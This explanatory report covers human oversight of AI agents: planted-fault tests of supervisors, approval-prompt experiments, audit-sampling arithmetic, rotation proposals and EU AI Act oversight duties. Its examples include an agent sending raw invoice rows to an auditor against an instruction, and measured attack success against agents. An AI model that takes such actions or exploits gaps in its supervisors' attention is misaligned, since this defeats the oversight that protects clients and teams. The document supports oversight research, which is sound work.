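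About 100 planted images per screener gave a first indication of who was good at the job, but about 200 were needed for a score reliable enough to justify sending someone for retraining. At the airport's rate, the invented team's supervisor would see a little over one planted fault a day and would need four months to reach 100. The figures of 100 and 200 are only a rough guide, because they depend on how much people differ from one another.

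Planted faults can also be too easy to spot. Screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, and in an earlier study screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors overall, but 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest. A team could therefore make its supervisor look more or less careful by changing the size of the planted errors.

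In project work, planted faults also need a safeguard. If the supervisor approves a client email with a planted error, the email must still be stopped before it is sent.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that a supervisor who misses a planted fault should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the score. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes counting the planted faults that both AI monitors and people miss. That figure is closer to what a client cares about, but it can look good even when the supervisor finds nothing, if the software finds almost everything. A team should therefore also record the share of faults that the supervisor finds.

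### Showing what lies behind a request

The measures so far try to make people look. Others try to ensure that people who look can see what is wrong.

Wickens described an air traffic simulation in which 48 people with experience in the field used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid worked perfectly for several blocks of trials, then recommended a move that put one aircraft in the path of another. The normal radar view showed little about height, but half the participants also had a side view of the aircraft, and they coped much better with this first failure. They also did slightly better in routine work, which led Wickens to suggest that such displays might be a "free lunch".

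The side view gave people the data they needed to judge the advice for themselves. The equivalent for a reassignment would be to show each developer's workload next to the agent's proposal. But the side view suited this failure unusually well, and project designers don't know in advance which facts will expose the agent's next mistake.

Hossain and colleagues tested a similar idea on approval prompts. Their redesigned prompt quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact file and recipient. It then describes the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps and the step awaiting approval. In the auditor example, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare the action with the instruction to send only totals. A separate recorder supplies the facts,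 so they don't depend on the agent's account.

The experiment compared four prompts, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
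| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information may not have helped further. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two prompts.

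The redesigned prompt took 17 seconds longer per item than the short description, or about 11 minutes a day for 40 items. People also found it more demanding. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, but people who see one unsafe request in a hundred may stop reading the longer prompt as well.

The software behind the prompt may be more useful than the prompt. It detected 107 of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it cut the share of successful attacks from 43% to 5% for one agent. It also stopped a few legitimate jobs. Such software could catch the email that promises a feature for Friday, but only if the tracker is up to date. Otherwise the prompt will describe the wrong consequence, and the supervisor may trust it more because it looks thorough. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested how people respond to wrong descriptions.

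### Deciding before the agent's answer appears

One remedy is to have supervisors write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, because a supervisor who has just read "move the release to Monday" will find it hard to think of other plans. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance on AI advice. Deciding first should also restore some of the understanding that people lose when they approve choices instead of making them.

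The drawback is that the supervisor has to do some of the work the agent was supposed to save. If deciding who should take over a late task takes ten minutes, doing it for every routine reassignment makes little sense. For a weekly release plan, a supervisor could first answer one question, such as "Can we still deliver on Friday?", and then compare that answer with the agent's. People may also resent the extra step. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

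People can notice a disagreement with an AI and still not act on it. In *EduPanel*, experts revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI's output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. They often seemed to recognise the errors but left their ratings unchanged. This is harmless when the expert's rating is the one that counts, but a supervisor who has doubts about an email has to stop it.

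### Proposals for friction, rotation and skill

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberately adding friction. Besides asking the user for a decision first, an agent could let the user choose whether to see its answer, or ask at important moments, "What assumption does this approval rest on?" It could also require explicit verification before a consequential step and offer several options instead of one.

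*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes similar suggestions, including that people should give a reason whether they agree or disagree with an AI system. This would change most approval screens, which let supervisors accept a plan with a click but require an explanation to reject it. But a supervisor reviewing 40 items a day could soon be pasting in the same reason each time.

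Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations enforce breaks, use shifts, and rotate people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also want people to do the underlying work regularly without AI, and companies to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. These proposals draw on research about fatigue and automation, but the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents.

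Even established rotation rules can be based on little evidence. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Rotation is also easier at an airport, because a new screener can judge the next bag without knowing about the last one, while a new project supervisor doesn't know what the previous one promised the client. Rotating two people who both know the project would avoid this problem, but many teams have only one such person.

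### Which items to audit

The invented team's supervisor can't check everything, so the team might audit a random sample. With *p* as the fault rate and *d* as the share of faults that a check finds, the chance that *n* checks find at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ

The table shows how many checks it takes to reach a 95% chance.

| Share of items that are faulty | Perfect checks | Checks that find half the faults | Time for the latter, at 6 minutes each |
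|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 6 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 60 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 600 hours |

If checks found 44% of faults, as in *EduPanel*, the middle row would rise from 598 checks to 680.

At the team's true fault rate of 1%, a supervisor who audited 4 items a day would need 150 working days to complete 598 checks. In that time, the agent would produce 6,000 items, about 60 of them faulty, and the vendor might well replace the model. A small random audit is therefore a poor way to catch a good agent's occasional mistakes.

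Checking is much better at exposing a high fault rate. If an update raised the rate to 10%, 59 checks would probably reveal it. Spreading them over 15 working days would delay the warning, so the team would do better to spend six hours on them straight after each update.

In everyday checking, the supervisor should choose items by how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose 3 of the 40 daily items are client emails, and a mistake in one of them wastes 40 hours, compared with 5 for any other item. Four checks take 24 minutes whichever items the supervisor chooses, so including all three emails takes no extra time.

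| Four checks a day | Average time saved |
|---|---|
| Four items at random | 9 minutes |
| All three emails and one other item at random | 37.5 minutes |

The random check takes more effort than its direct benefit justifies, but it gives the supervisor some chance of discovering that a supposedly safe kind of item has become risky.

AI reviewers could help choose which items a supervisor checks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. An email that leaves out a delay has the same kind of fault, so a supervisor should still read important emails that the software has passed. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it is unclear from this study how many sound items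 a supervisor would have to read.

### Matching the working mode to what supervisors catch

Assalaarachchi and colleagues assign working modes by a task's complexity and risk. The evidence on planted faults suggests adding a third criterion, the share of faults that the supervisor catches, but this is an untested inference.

The share of planted faults that a supervisor catches estimates *c* × *d*, where *c* is the share of items checked and *d* is the share of faults that a check finds. In the earlier example of confidential meeting notes, catching half the faults before sharing cut the average loss from 24 minutes to 12. If the supervisor catches only 14%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands, the loss is still about 21 minutes, even though the approval step looks the same.

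| What a mistake would do | The supervisor catches most planted faults | The supervisor catches few |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, or harm the team can reverse | Guided mode, with reviews of a sample | Guided mode, with software checks and no reliance on the reviews |
| Serious harm that the team can't reverse | Supervised mode, with approval before the act | AI-assisted mode, or a second reviewer, until the share improves |

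When a supervisor often misses an agent's errors, the team doesn't always have to give the agent less freedom. It can stop reviewing reminders if the reviews find nothing. For client emails, the supervisor needs to do more of the work, or someone else needs to check the emails.

The team should not change modes on the basis of a few results. If a supervisor catches 10 of 20 planted faults, the supervisor's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If the supervisor catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The team also needs separate figures for different kinds of fault, because a supervisor who spots every wrong date may never notice a missing task.

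### The legal duty in the EU

The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can, in Mitchell and colleagues' summary, monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, and override or reverse what the system does. The article also names automation bias, and requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

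Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since most of the students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned still missed the first fault that set off no alarm. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of faults that overseers must find.

Only some project agents are high-risk. Annex III of the Act includes systems intended to allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, and systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. This wording probably covers an agent that gives a late task to the developer with the best record of meeting deadlines, or one that rates developers in its status reports, but probably not one that gives the task to whoever is free. It is uncertain whether it covers agents that do a little of each.

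The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to listed systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company should confirm that the postponement has become law before relying on the later date.
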